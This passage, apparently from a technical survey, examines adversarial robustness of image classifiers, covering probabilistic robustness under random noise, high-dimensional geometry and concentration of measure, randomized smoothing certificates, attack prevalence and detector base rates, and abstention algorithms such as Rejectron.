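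The paper's own estimator generates low-resolution perturbations from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. A small neural network sets the mixture's parameters. The estimator enlarges the perturbations to image size and compresses them to fit the budget. Training adjusts the mixture to cause as many errors as possible.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255 per color value, a standard network kept 97.2% of its correct predictions under uniform noise, 76.3% under the learned noise, and none under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Across twelve combinations of network and dataset, between 52% and 87% of correct predictions survived the learned noise, and at most 0.02% survived AutoAttack. In every case the learned-noise result was closer to the uniform-noise result than to the worst case.

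Some of this gap comes from the estimator. The paper proves that letting the noise depend on the input cannot raise the true minimum. But on the same CIFAR-10 network, the score was 73.3% when the noise was independent of the image and its label, and 84.2% when it depended on the image. Noise that depended on both image and label gave 76.3%, even though noise that depended on the label alone, a special case, gave 64.9%. The search evidently stopped short of the minimum. The paper calls its estimate conservative, but a fitted distribution can only give an upper bound on the true minimum, just as an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

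### Sampling and searching

The case for probabilistic robustness is strongest when perturbations arise by chance, as with a vibrating sensor, and no adversary is choosing the most damaging one. Engineers also routinely accept a small risk of failure, and demanding none may make the system worse at its ordinary work. A tolerance applied to each input has an advantage over a simple average, because an average error of 1% could mean that one input in a hundred fails under every perturbation. Requiring every input to pass at $\rho=0.01$ prevents this by limiting each input's failures to 1% of its perturbations.

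Whether a 1% error rate is tolerable depends on how often the system encounters perturbed inputs. At that rate, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second could make an error about every three seconds if the noise in each picture were independent.

The security objection is that an attacker searches for a failure instead of drawing perturbations at random. Robey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for which 88.6% of test images passed at $\rho=0.01$, but its accuracy under a gradient-based attack was 0.7%. A low $R_\rho$ alone doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee. Some methods do derive one from noise, such as randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input.

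Advocates can reply that the worst-case attacker is also unrealistic. *On Proper Learnability* suggests that an adversary who searches every perturbation may be too strong, particularly in high dimensions, and proposes a computationally limited alternative, the lazy adversary. But a damaging search can be fast. In the experiments of *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, testing the CIFAR-10 network against uniform noise took 2.6 seconds, and attacking it with three gradient steps per image took 3.0 seconds. The attack reduced the share of surviving predictions from 97.2% to 3.1%, but it needed access to the network's gradients, which an outsider may not have.

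*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* presents its score as a complement to adversarial robustness, meant for random disturbances whose distribution is unknown. That answers the objection for sensor noise, but the paper also includes unsophisticated attackers who try random noise, and their chance of success depends on the number of attempts. If an input fails on 1% of perturbations, an attacker has an even chance of success after 69 independent tries and a 99% chance after 459. If it fails on one in a million, an even chance takes about 693,000 tries, which may be enough protection if the system limits how often anyone can submit an input.

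## What error under random noise implies about the worst case

The CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues trained classified most images correctly under random noise but almost none under a gradient-based attack. Much of that difference comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Suppose an input lies at distance $\epsilon/2$ from a flat decision boundary in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who can move the input a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$ can always cross the boundary by moving straight toward it.

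Gaussian noise with a typical length of $\epsilon$ spreads that length over all 3,072 directions. Only the component toward the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is $\sigma=\epsilon/\sqrt{3072}$, or about $0.018\,\epsilon$. The boundary is therefore 27.7 standard deviations away, and

$$\Pr[\text{error}]=\Phi(-27.7)\approx 2\times10^{-169},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. No feasible amount of random testing would find this error.

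### The square root of the dimension

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure both random and worst-case robustness as distances. The random distance is how far an input must move along a random direction, forward or backward, before its label changes. The worst-case distance is the shortest distance to the decision boundary. A step of length $t$ in a random direction typically brings the input only about $t/\sqrt d$ closer to a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions, so the random distance is on the order of $\sqrt d$ times the worst-case distance. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55.

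They also consider an attacker who can search, but only among combinations of $m$ randomly chosen directions. If $r^*$ is the shortest perturbation that changes the label and $r_m$ is the shortest one available to this attacker, then

$$\|r_m\|\approx\sqrt{\frac dm}\;\|r^*\|.$$

This is the random case when $m=1$, where the length varies considerably from draw to draw, and the ordinary worst case when $m=d$. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only 10 times the minimum length, which may still be too faint to notice. Limiting an attacker to random directions is therefore weak protection unless there are very few of them.

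For a neural network, the theorem requires a nearly flat boundary between each pair of neighboring classes. The boundary's radius of curvature must be at least $5d/m$ times the distance from the input. For one random direction ($m = 1$) in CIFAR-10, that is more than 15,000 times the distance. Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat. They also tested the formula on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With $m$ as low as 1% of $d$, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. In one demonstration, they changed a network's answer by adding an invisible pattern made from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

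In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extend the analysis to other noise distributions and report that their bounds accurately predict how image classifiers behave.

### Working backward from noise errors

The same geometry also lets us infer the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise. If a linear classifier fails on a share $\mu$ of Gaussian perturbations of an input, with $\mu$ below one half and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the nearest error is at distance exactly $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%. The nearest error is then at distance 0.23, less than one-twentieth of the noise's typical length of 5.54 in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions.

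Networks aren't linear, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for any classifier. It states that, among all regions with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the smallest neighborhoods. Let $E$ be the region where the classifier is wrong, assuming that noise doesn't change the correct label. Then

$$\Pr\big[\text{noisy input lies within } t \text{ of } E\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac t\sigma\Big).$$

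The right side equals one half at $t=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. In the example, at least half of the noisy images are therefore within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47. The bound holds for every architecture and training method.

The theorem is about distance from the *noisy* images, however, and the clean image can be much farther from an error. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ nearly always has a length close to 5.54, and only 1% of draws are longer than about 5.7. A classifier that fails exactly when the perturbation is longer than this has the same 1% error rate, but an attacker starting from the clean image would need a perturbation of length about 5.7. The noisy images are still close to errors, as the theorem requires.

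Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks resemble this classifier or the linear one. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, that distance was close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network departed from the prediction most, with errors somewhat farther away than predicted.

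The nearest error can still be much closer than the linear formula predicts. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies received the label "miniature poodle", and from that rate the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found an error at 0.189, but an attack allowed to cause any wrong label found one at 0.024.

For noisy images, five networks were close to the isoperimetric limit, so moving errors much farther away would require a much lower error rate under noise. At $\sigma=0.1$, a median distance of 0.5 from a noisy image to the nearest error requires an error rate below about three in ten million, and a median distance of 1 requires a rate below $10^{-23}$.

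Ford and colleagues propose checking claimed defenses by measuring accuracy in noise. Several published ImageNet defenses, including JPEG compression and random resizing, had stopped gradient-based attacks only by making the gradients useless. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this check would have raised suspicion. But a defense that works can also fail the check. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was no more accurate in noise.

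### When clean inputs must be near errors

In the isoperimetric argument, the Gaussian distribution comes from the added noise. A similar conclusion about unperturbed inputs requires an assumption about the data, usually concentration of measure, which means that nearly all inputs lie close to any region containing a substantial share of them.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) study an artificial problem with this property in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere an input is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere, so that the correct label never changed, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest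 two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They prove that if a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to an error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

in $n$ dimensions. With $n=500$ and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10. Doubling the distance requires an error rate of about two in a million. Across 60 training runs, with three architectures and several sizes of training set, the measured distances were close to this limit.

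Adversarial examples are still avoidable on the spheres, because an attacker can't find errors in a classifier that makes none. A simpler network with quadratic units reached a perfect solution when trained on unlimited data. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started that network from a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss kept falling, but the worst case got worse, and after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors again.

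Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, generalize the argument to any concentrated distribution. They use the concentration function

$$\alpha(b)=1-\inf\big\{\Pr[x\text{ is within }b\text{ of }A]\;:\;\Pr[A]\ge\tfrac12\big\},$$

the largest share of inputs that can be more than $b$ away from a region $A$ containing at least half of them. If a classifier's ordinary error exceeds $\alpha(b)$, its adversarial risk at budget $b$ exceeds one half.

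The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at least half of the inputs were more than $b$ from any error. By the definition of $\alpha$, at most a share $\alpha(b)$ of all inputs could be more than $b$ from that half. The errors make up a larger share than this, so at least one error must be within $b$ of that half, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the inputs are therefore within $b$ of an error, and applying concentration again shows that nearly all inputs are within some larger distance of one.

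For inputs made of $n$ independent bits, $\alpha(b)\le 2e^{-b^2/n}$. If a classifier has 1% ordinary error on inputs of 10,000 bits, an attacker who can flip 231 bits can make it fail on more than half of inputs, and 462 flips are enough for 99%. These budgets use the error-region definition, so the flips may also change the correct label. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an efficient algorithm can find such attacks when the input's components are independent.

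The theorem applies to every classifier, but only if the data are concentrated. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves similar results for the sphere and for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The pixels of a photograph aren't independent, though, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated.

Later measurements suggest that image distributions aren't concentrated enough to explain the failures of current networks. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the data, while the errors of an ordinary network with 0.7% error were at an average distance of 1.3. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reports a large gap, in most settings, between the robustness of the best robust networks and the limits that concentration implies.

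*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates that concentration alone would allow an adversarial risk as low as 6.3% on CIFAR-10 when each color value can change by up to 8/255. It concludes that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on the datasets it studies. But the 6.3% is for a hypothetical classifier that may be impossible to learn. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) refines such estimates with data on how often people disagree about an image's label.

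Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, point out that people are quite robust at visual tasks, so the general impossibility results may not apply to natural images. They prove that whether a robust classifier exists depends on whether the data occupy only a small volume of the input space, a property they also call concentration, although here it helps the defender.

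### Randomized smoothing

So far, noise errors have served only to locate failures. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use noise accuracy to prove that no attack within a certain distance can succeed. To do so, they replace the network $f$ with a voting classifier:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+z)=c\big].$$

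In words, $g$ adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. If the winning label has a vote share of at least $p_A$ and every other label has at most $p_B$, no perturbation of Euclidean length less than

$$R=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the result. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set $p_B=1-p_A$, which gives $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. At a noise level of 0.5 and a vote share of 0.99, the certified radius is $0.5\times2.326=1.16$.

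The proof, in the two-class case, looks for the network that would make the vote as fragile as possible. An attacker's perturbation $\delta$ moves the center of the noise from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Among all networks that give the winning label a share $p_A$ at $x$, the one whose share falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its new share is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}\sigma\Big),$$

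which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other network loses fewer votes. The radius can't be improved without more information about the network, since the vote really does change just beyond $R$ for a flat boundary.

Ford and colleagues calculate the same distance from an error rate of $1-p_A$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a 1% error rate, the distance is 0.23. This is an upper limit on the distance from the typical noisy image to the network's nearest error. For the voting classifier, it is a lower limit on the distance from the original image to the nearest image with a different label.

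The radius is tiny compared with the noise. In the worked example, noise in 3,072 dimensions has a typical length of about 28, and the certificate covers attacks up to length 1.16. But the network has to classify very noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues train it on images with added noise. Their ImageNet results show how quickly accuracy falls as the required radius grows:

| Certified radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise level $\sigma$ |
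|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the voting classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. The measure has to include correctness because a certificate shows only that the label won't change, and a stable label can still be wrong.

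### The certificate belongs to the vote

The guarantee covers the voting classifier, not the network inside it. Like the altered toy classifier that was wrong on every clean input, a network can mislabel an image and the inputs closest to it but label 99% of its noisy copies correctly. The voting classifier then still has a certified radius of 1.16, but running the network once on that image, without the vote, gives a wrong answer even with no attack. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) likewise identifies the smoothed classifier as the certified model.

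The vote shares are also estimates. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to calculate a lower bound on its share, with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get that label, the certified radius in the example is just under 1.15.

Even a unanimous vote can't certify an arbitrarily large radius. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound on the true share is $0.001^{1/n}$, so the largest possible radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.001^{1/n})$. For $\sigma=0.5$:

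| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Increasing the number of copies from 100,000 to 1,000,000 adds only 0.26 to the radius. With 100,000 copies, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100.

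But with so few copies, the program abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images. An attacker can make it abstain much more often by choosing a perturbation that is just inside the certified radius and leaves the vote almost tied. The certificate guarantees that the true majority won't change, but not that a limited sample will identify it.

The radius also depends on how distance is measured. If every color value in a 224-by-224 color image changes at once, a Euclidean certificate of 0.5 covers the change only if each value moves by at most a third of one brightness step. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits this kind of conversion from Euclidean certificates with state-of-the-art results when the limit is on the largest change to any value.

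### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The same paper names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for Euclidean certificates. A Lipschitz network has a known limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. If the top label leads by a margin $m$ and the lead can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the label can't change within a distance of $m/L$ from the input. This certificate applies to the network itself and needs no sampling.

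*LipNeXt* (2026) extends such networks to billions of parameters. It criticizes smoothing because the method takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and can issue false certificates. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean up to 10 expected false certificates among 10,000 images, which the paper argues is unacceptable where security is critical.

Much recent work on smoothing tries to make the underlying network handle noise better. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a popular approach, which adds noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to undo noise) and classifies the result. The cleaned images differ somewhat from natural ones, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significantly better certificates after training the classifier to tolerate that difference. On ImageNet, *Adaptive Diffusion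 Denoised Smoothing* (2025) improves on an earlier diffusion method by two percentage points at radius zero, but the advantage shrinks at larger radii.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 78.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0, measuring perturbations by the sum of the changes to all color values. The best earlier method in its comparison reaches 43.7%. The paper saves computation by replacing most of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. The 78.4% figure is a certificate only if that calculation accounts for the error in the approximation.

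Using few noisy samples can also make certificates pessimistic. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only 200 noisy copies per input and finds certified accuracy up to 30 percentage points below accuracy under attack. The paper attributes the gap to the small sample, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the attack budget and the certificate use different measures of distance. The attacks also came from a different model, so stronger ones might have succeeded more often.

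## Theory of attackers who choose the input or are only sometimes present

In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, randomized smoothing certified a correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, so an attacker who chooses the image will look for an error among the other 51%.

Suppose a share $v$ of inputs is vulnerable and the attacker draws starting inputs at random until one works. The probability of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is

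$$1-(1-v)^n.$$

With $v=1\%$ and $n=100$, the chance of at least one success is 63%. The first success takes $1/v$ tries on average, so reducing the vulnerable share from 1% to 0.1% means the attacker needs ten times as many tries on average. That may be enough if each failure has serious consequences for the attacker. For example, Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban someone the first time they try to upload a prohibited image. The reduction helps little if the attacker can automate the tries.

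An attacker with a copy of the model can search privately for a vulnerable input and submit only that one. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) adds that the attacker can repeat that input indefinitely. The model's error rate on the attacker's inputs is then 100%, however small $v$ is.

Sometimes a group chooses the input. Gilmer and colleagues imagine several people whose faces are on an area's ban list and who want to get any one member of their group past the cameras. They succeed if the system fails to recognize just one of them, even if it recognizes the others every time.

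### Ordinary errors as attacks

An attacker who chooses the input may not need to perturb it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs and hopes the classifier makes a mistake. Every classifier with nonzero test error is vulnerable to this attack, and many published defenses against small perturbations increase test error.

Two image classifiers that researchers scored with and without an attack show how much this can matter. A standard network labeled 94.85% of clean images correctly and none under attack, while an adversarially trained one scored 83.83% and 46.34%. If the attacker tries random images, the average number of tries until the first error is:

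| Network | Unmodified images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.4 | 1.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 6.2 | 1.9 |

Adversarial training makes the network about three times as easy to break with unmodified images. An attacker who perturbs the images needs, on average, less than one extra try because of the training.

Gilmer and colleagues collected examples of people fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The successful pictures included a granola bar and a traffic cone, and the people who took them presumably had no expertise in machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with easily visible changes that left the digit readable. Altering only the background reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image caused an error after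 a median of six queries, without access to the network's weights or training data.

They conclude that anyone who raises test error should assume the system has become less secure, unless they know enough about the attacker to argue otherwise. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissents in a separate subsection. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find and repeat them. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction given by the network's gradient. These images occupy zero volume in the space of all images, but they cause errors on most undefended networks with very high probability. The standard network is therefore the easier target for an attacker who has the gradient, even though it mislabels fewer unmodified images. An attacker without the gradient may have to rely on ordinary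 errors.

### Comparison with a cryptographic game

Cryptographers also assume that the attacker chooses the inputs, but they average over different things. A standard definition of secure encryption uses a game:

1. The defender draws a secret key at random and flips a hidden coin.
2. The adversary chooses any two messages of equal length.
3. The defender encrypts one of them, as the coin decides, and returns the result.
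4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the adversary's advantage is the distance between its success probability and one half. The success probability is an average over the key, the coin and any other random choices by either side, but not over messages, because the adversary can choose the pair on which the encryption is weakest.

The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below the inverse of any fixed power of the key length. The requirement is this strict because attackers can try repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is at most $n$ times the chance in a single try. If a single try succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, then the chance of any success in $2^{60}$ tries, more than a billion billion, is at most $2^{-68}$. If a single try succeeds with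 probability 1%, a few hundred tries are enough to make a success likely.

In a similar game for classifiers, the defender would train a network on randomly sampled data from a random starting point. The attacker would study the network, choose one input and win if the network mislabeled it. The attacker's success probability would be an average over the randomness in training, but not over inputs. A defender using one of today's image classifiers would lose almost every time, because the attacker could search a test set for an image that the network mislabels.

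This game is still less strict than requiring $R_{\max}(h)=0$, since the attacker has to *find* the error with a feasible amount of computation. Cryptographers rely on the same distinction with hash functions, which reduce data of any length to a short string. Some pairs of inputs must produce the same string because there are more inputs than strings, yet a hash function can be secure if nobody can feasibly find such a pair. But cryptographers design these functions around problems they believe to be hard, whereas an attacker can often find an error in an ordinary network with a few gradient steps.

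### An attacker who is sometimes absent

Suppose a share $\pi$ of inputs comes from an attacker who perturbs randomly drawn inputs, and the rest are clean. The classifier's overall risk is then

$$R_\pi(h)=(1-\pi)\,R(h)+\pi\,R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h).$$

Of the two networks above, the adversarially trained one makes 11.02 percentage points more errors on clean images and 46.34 points fewer on attacked ones. It therefore has the lower overall risk only if $46.34\,\pi>11.02\,(1-\pi)$, or

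$$\pi>\frac{11.02}{11.02+46.34}\approx19.2\%.$$

At a prevalence of 19.2%, both networks make errors on about 23.4% of inputs. At a prevalence of 1%, the standard network makes errors on 6.1% of inputs and the other network on 16.5%.

The calculation treats all errors as equally costly. If an error costs $c_0$ on a clean input and $c_1$ on an attacked one, the break-even prevalence becomes

$$\pi^*=\frac{11.02\,c_0}{11.02\,c_0+46.34\,c_1}.$$

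| Cost of an error on an attacked input, relative to a clean one | Break-even prevalence |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 70.4% |
| Equal | 19.2% |
| 10 times | 2.3% |
| 100 times | 0.24% |

The row that applies depends on the application. Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting a spam message through, and this difference would raise the break-even point. If a successful attack opens a locked door and a clean error only makes someone try again, the break-even point may be well below 1%.

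Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, in which a defense called ALP was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A second defense was never the best choice, although it had higher clean accuracy than ALP and higher accuracy under attack than the undefended network. Each network's overall risk is a straight line in $\pi$, and a network that is second best at both ends can still have a higher risk than at least one of the others at every value of $\pi$ in between. For example, a third network with errors on 10% of clean images and 90% of attacked ones would have a risk of 25.4% at the 19.2% break-even point above, where the other two have a risk of 23.4%.

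Goodfellow uses the comparison to argue that it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. But a fixed $\pi$ does not account for attackers choosing where to attack. Suppose a company measures a prevalence of 10%, calculates a risk of 14.6% for the standard network and 19.9% for the adversarially trained one, and so deploys the standard network. Attackers learn that they always succeed against it, and the prevalence rises to 30%. The risk is now 33.6%, compared with the 19.9% that the adversarially trained network would have had if the prevalence had stayed at 10%.

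A company with a robust network can make the opposite mistake. It may see few attacks, conclude that it doesn't need the protection and remove it, which brings the attackers back. A fair comparison therefore has to use the prevalence of attacks that each classifier would face once deployed, which nobody can measure from past data alone.

The formula also assumes that attackers start from randomly drawn inputs. If they instead keep submitting one input that already fools the network, both networks fail on every attacked input. The standard network then has the lower risk at any attack prevalence below 100%, because it makes fewer errors on clean inputs.

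### The base-rate problem for attack detectors

A defender could try to detect and block attacks instead of making every prediction robust, but this is also difficult when attacks are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that watch a computer network for intruders.

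If a detector flags a share $t$ of attacks and a share $f$ of clean inputs, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

$$\Pr[\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}]=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In the journal version, Axelsson (2000) illustrates the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. At the same accuracy and base rate, an attack detector would flag 99 of the 100 attacks in a million inputs, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs.

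Catching the last attack would barely change this. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. But at a prevalence of 19%, about 96% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead. Evidence from several inputs can help considerably. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and the detector's errors are independent, an account that sets off the alarm twice in a row has about an even chance of being malicious, and one that sets it off three times in a row has a 99% chance.

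An attacker who knows the detector can also reduce $t$. Goldwasser and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner studied ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples and bypassed them all.

### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

A classifier that may abstain only has to recognize inputs that it can't label reliably, whether or not an attacker sent them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this allows guarantees with no limit on how the attacker changes the inputs.

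They assume that the training inputs are independent draws from a distribution $P$, that their labels are correct, and that the true labeling rule belongs to a known class with VC dimension $d$. The attacker may replace any of the test inputs with arbitrary ones but can't change the labeling rule. The classifier must also see the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before it decides where to abstain, because otherwise it couldn't detect an attacker exploiting the same mistake repeatedly.

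Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on $n$ labeled training inputs.
2. Receive $n$ test inputs from an attacker who may know $h$ and the training data.
3. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training input but disagrees on more than a share $\epsilon_0$ of the test batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
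4. Repeat step 3 until no such classifier exists.

The true labeling rule also agrees with $h$ on every training input. If the unrejected inputs that $h$ gets wrong made up more than a fraction $\epsilon_0$ of the test batch, the true rule would qualify in step 3 and the algorithm would continue. So when the algorithm stops, these errors make up at most a fraction $\epsilon_0$ of the batch.

Rejectron never rejects a training input, so it should rarely reject new inputs from the same distribution. But each round makes the rejection rule more complicated, and there can be up to $1/\epsilon_0$ rounds. As a result, the bound on clean rejections is roughly $d/(n\epsilon_0)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a stricter limit on errors causes more rejections. The two bounds balance when both are about $\sqrt{d/n}$. More exactly, with probability at least $1-\delta$, both are at most

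$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

For $d=10$, this is about 17% with 10,000 training inputs and 2% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an error on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ is unavoidable for some classes. Ordinary learning achieves an error of about $d/n$ when training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

The theorem limits only false rejections. If the attacker replaces every test input with nonsense, the classifier should reject the whole batch. If the attacker replaces only a share $\pi$, the share of rejections is at most $\epsilon^*+\pi$. For a shift from $P$ to another distribution $Q$, *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) similarly shows that the rejection rate under $Q$ exceeds the rate under $P$ by at most the statistical distance between the two.

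This guarantee is strong against an attacker who wants a high error rate but much weaker against one who needs a single success, since a 2% limit on a batch of a million inputs allows 20,000 errors. The bound also requires a simple class of classifiers. A network with a VC dimension of ten million would need about 600 million training inputs to bring $\epsilon^*$ below 100%.

If no classifier in the class is perfect, the guarantee weakens further. Suppose the best one errs on a share $\eta$ of both training and test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can then guarantee a total rate of errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. With $\eta=1\%$, that is 10%, up to a constant factor.

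Goldwasser and colleagues also tried a version of the algorithm that needs no training labels. In one experiment with handwritten letters, they found test images that a classifier got wrong and repeated them many times. In another, they added capital letters to a test set for a classifier trained only on lower-case ones. The algorithm kept accuracy high, and most of what it rejected was the repeated images or the capitals. They warn against using abstention when a group of people is underrepresented in the training data, because most of the rejected inputs could come from that group.

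Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors, which can be computationally hard. For basic classes such as half-spaces, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms whose running time grows manageably with the input's dimension. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which applies abstention to systems that learn by imitating an expert, recent efficient algorithms need assumptions only about the training distribution. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to test whether a change in the inputs is harmful.

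### Abstaining on a stream of inputs

Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of inputs drawn independently from a clean distribution, where an attacker can insert any number of other inputs into the stream. The learner predicts or abstains on each input and then sees the correct label, but is never told which ones the attacker inserted. As in Rejectron's setting, the true labeling rule belongs to a known class and the attacker can't change it.

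The learner's score counts every wrong prediction but counts abstentions only on clean inputs. Ignoring abstentions on the attacker's inputs makes sense if a doctor or driver can take over, but it makes less sense if the attacker aims to overwhelm that person with work.

The simplest case is a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1. If the learner cannot abstain, an attacker can keep choosing points in the interval where the threshold might still be and can cause mistakes in a constant share of rounds. A learner that abstains throughout that interval never makes a mistake. Among $n$ clean inputs, only the nearest one on each side of the threshold could have caused an abstention if it had arrived last. The $n$th clean input therefore causes an abstention with probability at most $2/n$, which adds up to about $2\log T$ abstentions on clean inputs over $T$ rounds, or about 28 over a million rounds.

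With more complex rules, a learner that waits for certainty may abstain far too often. Goel and colleagues instead let it guess when it would learn from a mistake. For a learner that knows the clean distribution, they define $\rho_k$ as the probability that the rules still consistent with past labels can label $k$ fresh clean inputs in every possible combination. The learner abstains if both answers would leave $\rho_k$ at 60% or more of its current value. Otherwise it predicts the answer that leaves $\rho_k$ larger, so a mistake reduces $\rho_k$ by at least 40%. Once $\rho_k$ is small enough, the learner uses $\rho_{k-1}$ instead. The method makes about $d^2\log T$ mistakes and abstains on at most $6d$ clean inputs on average.

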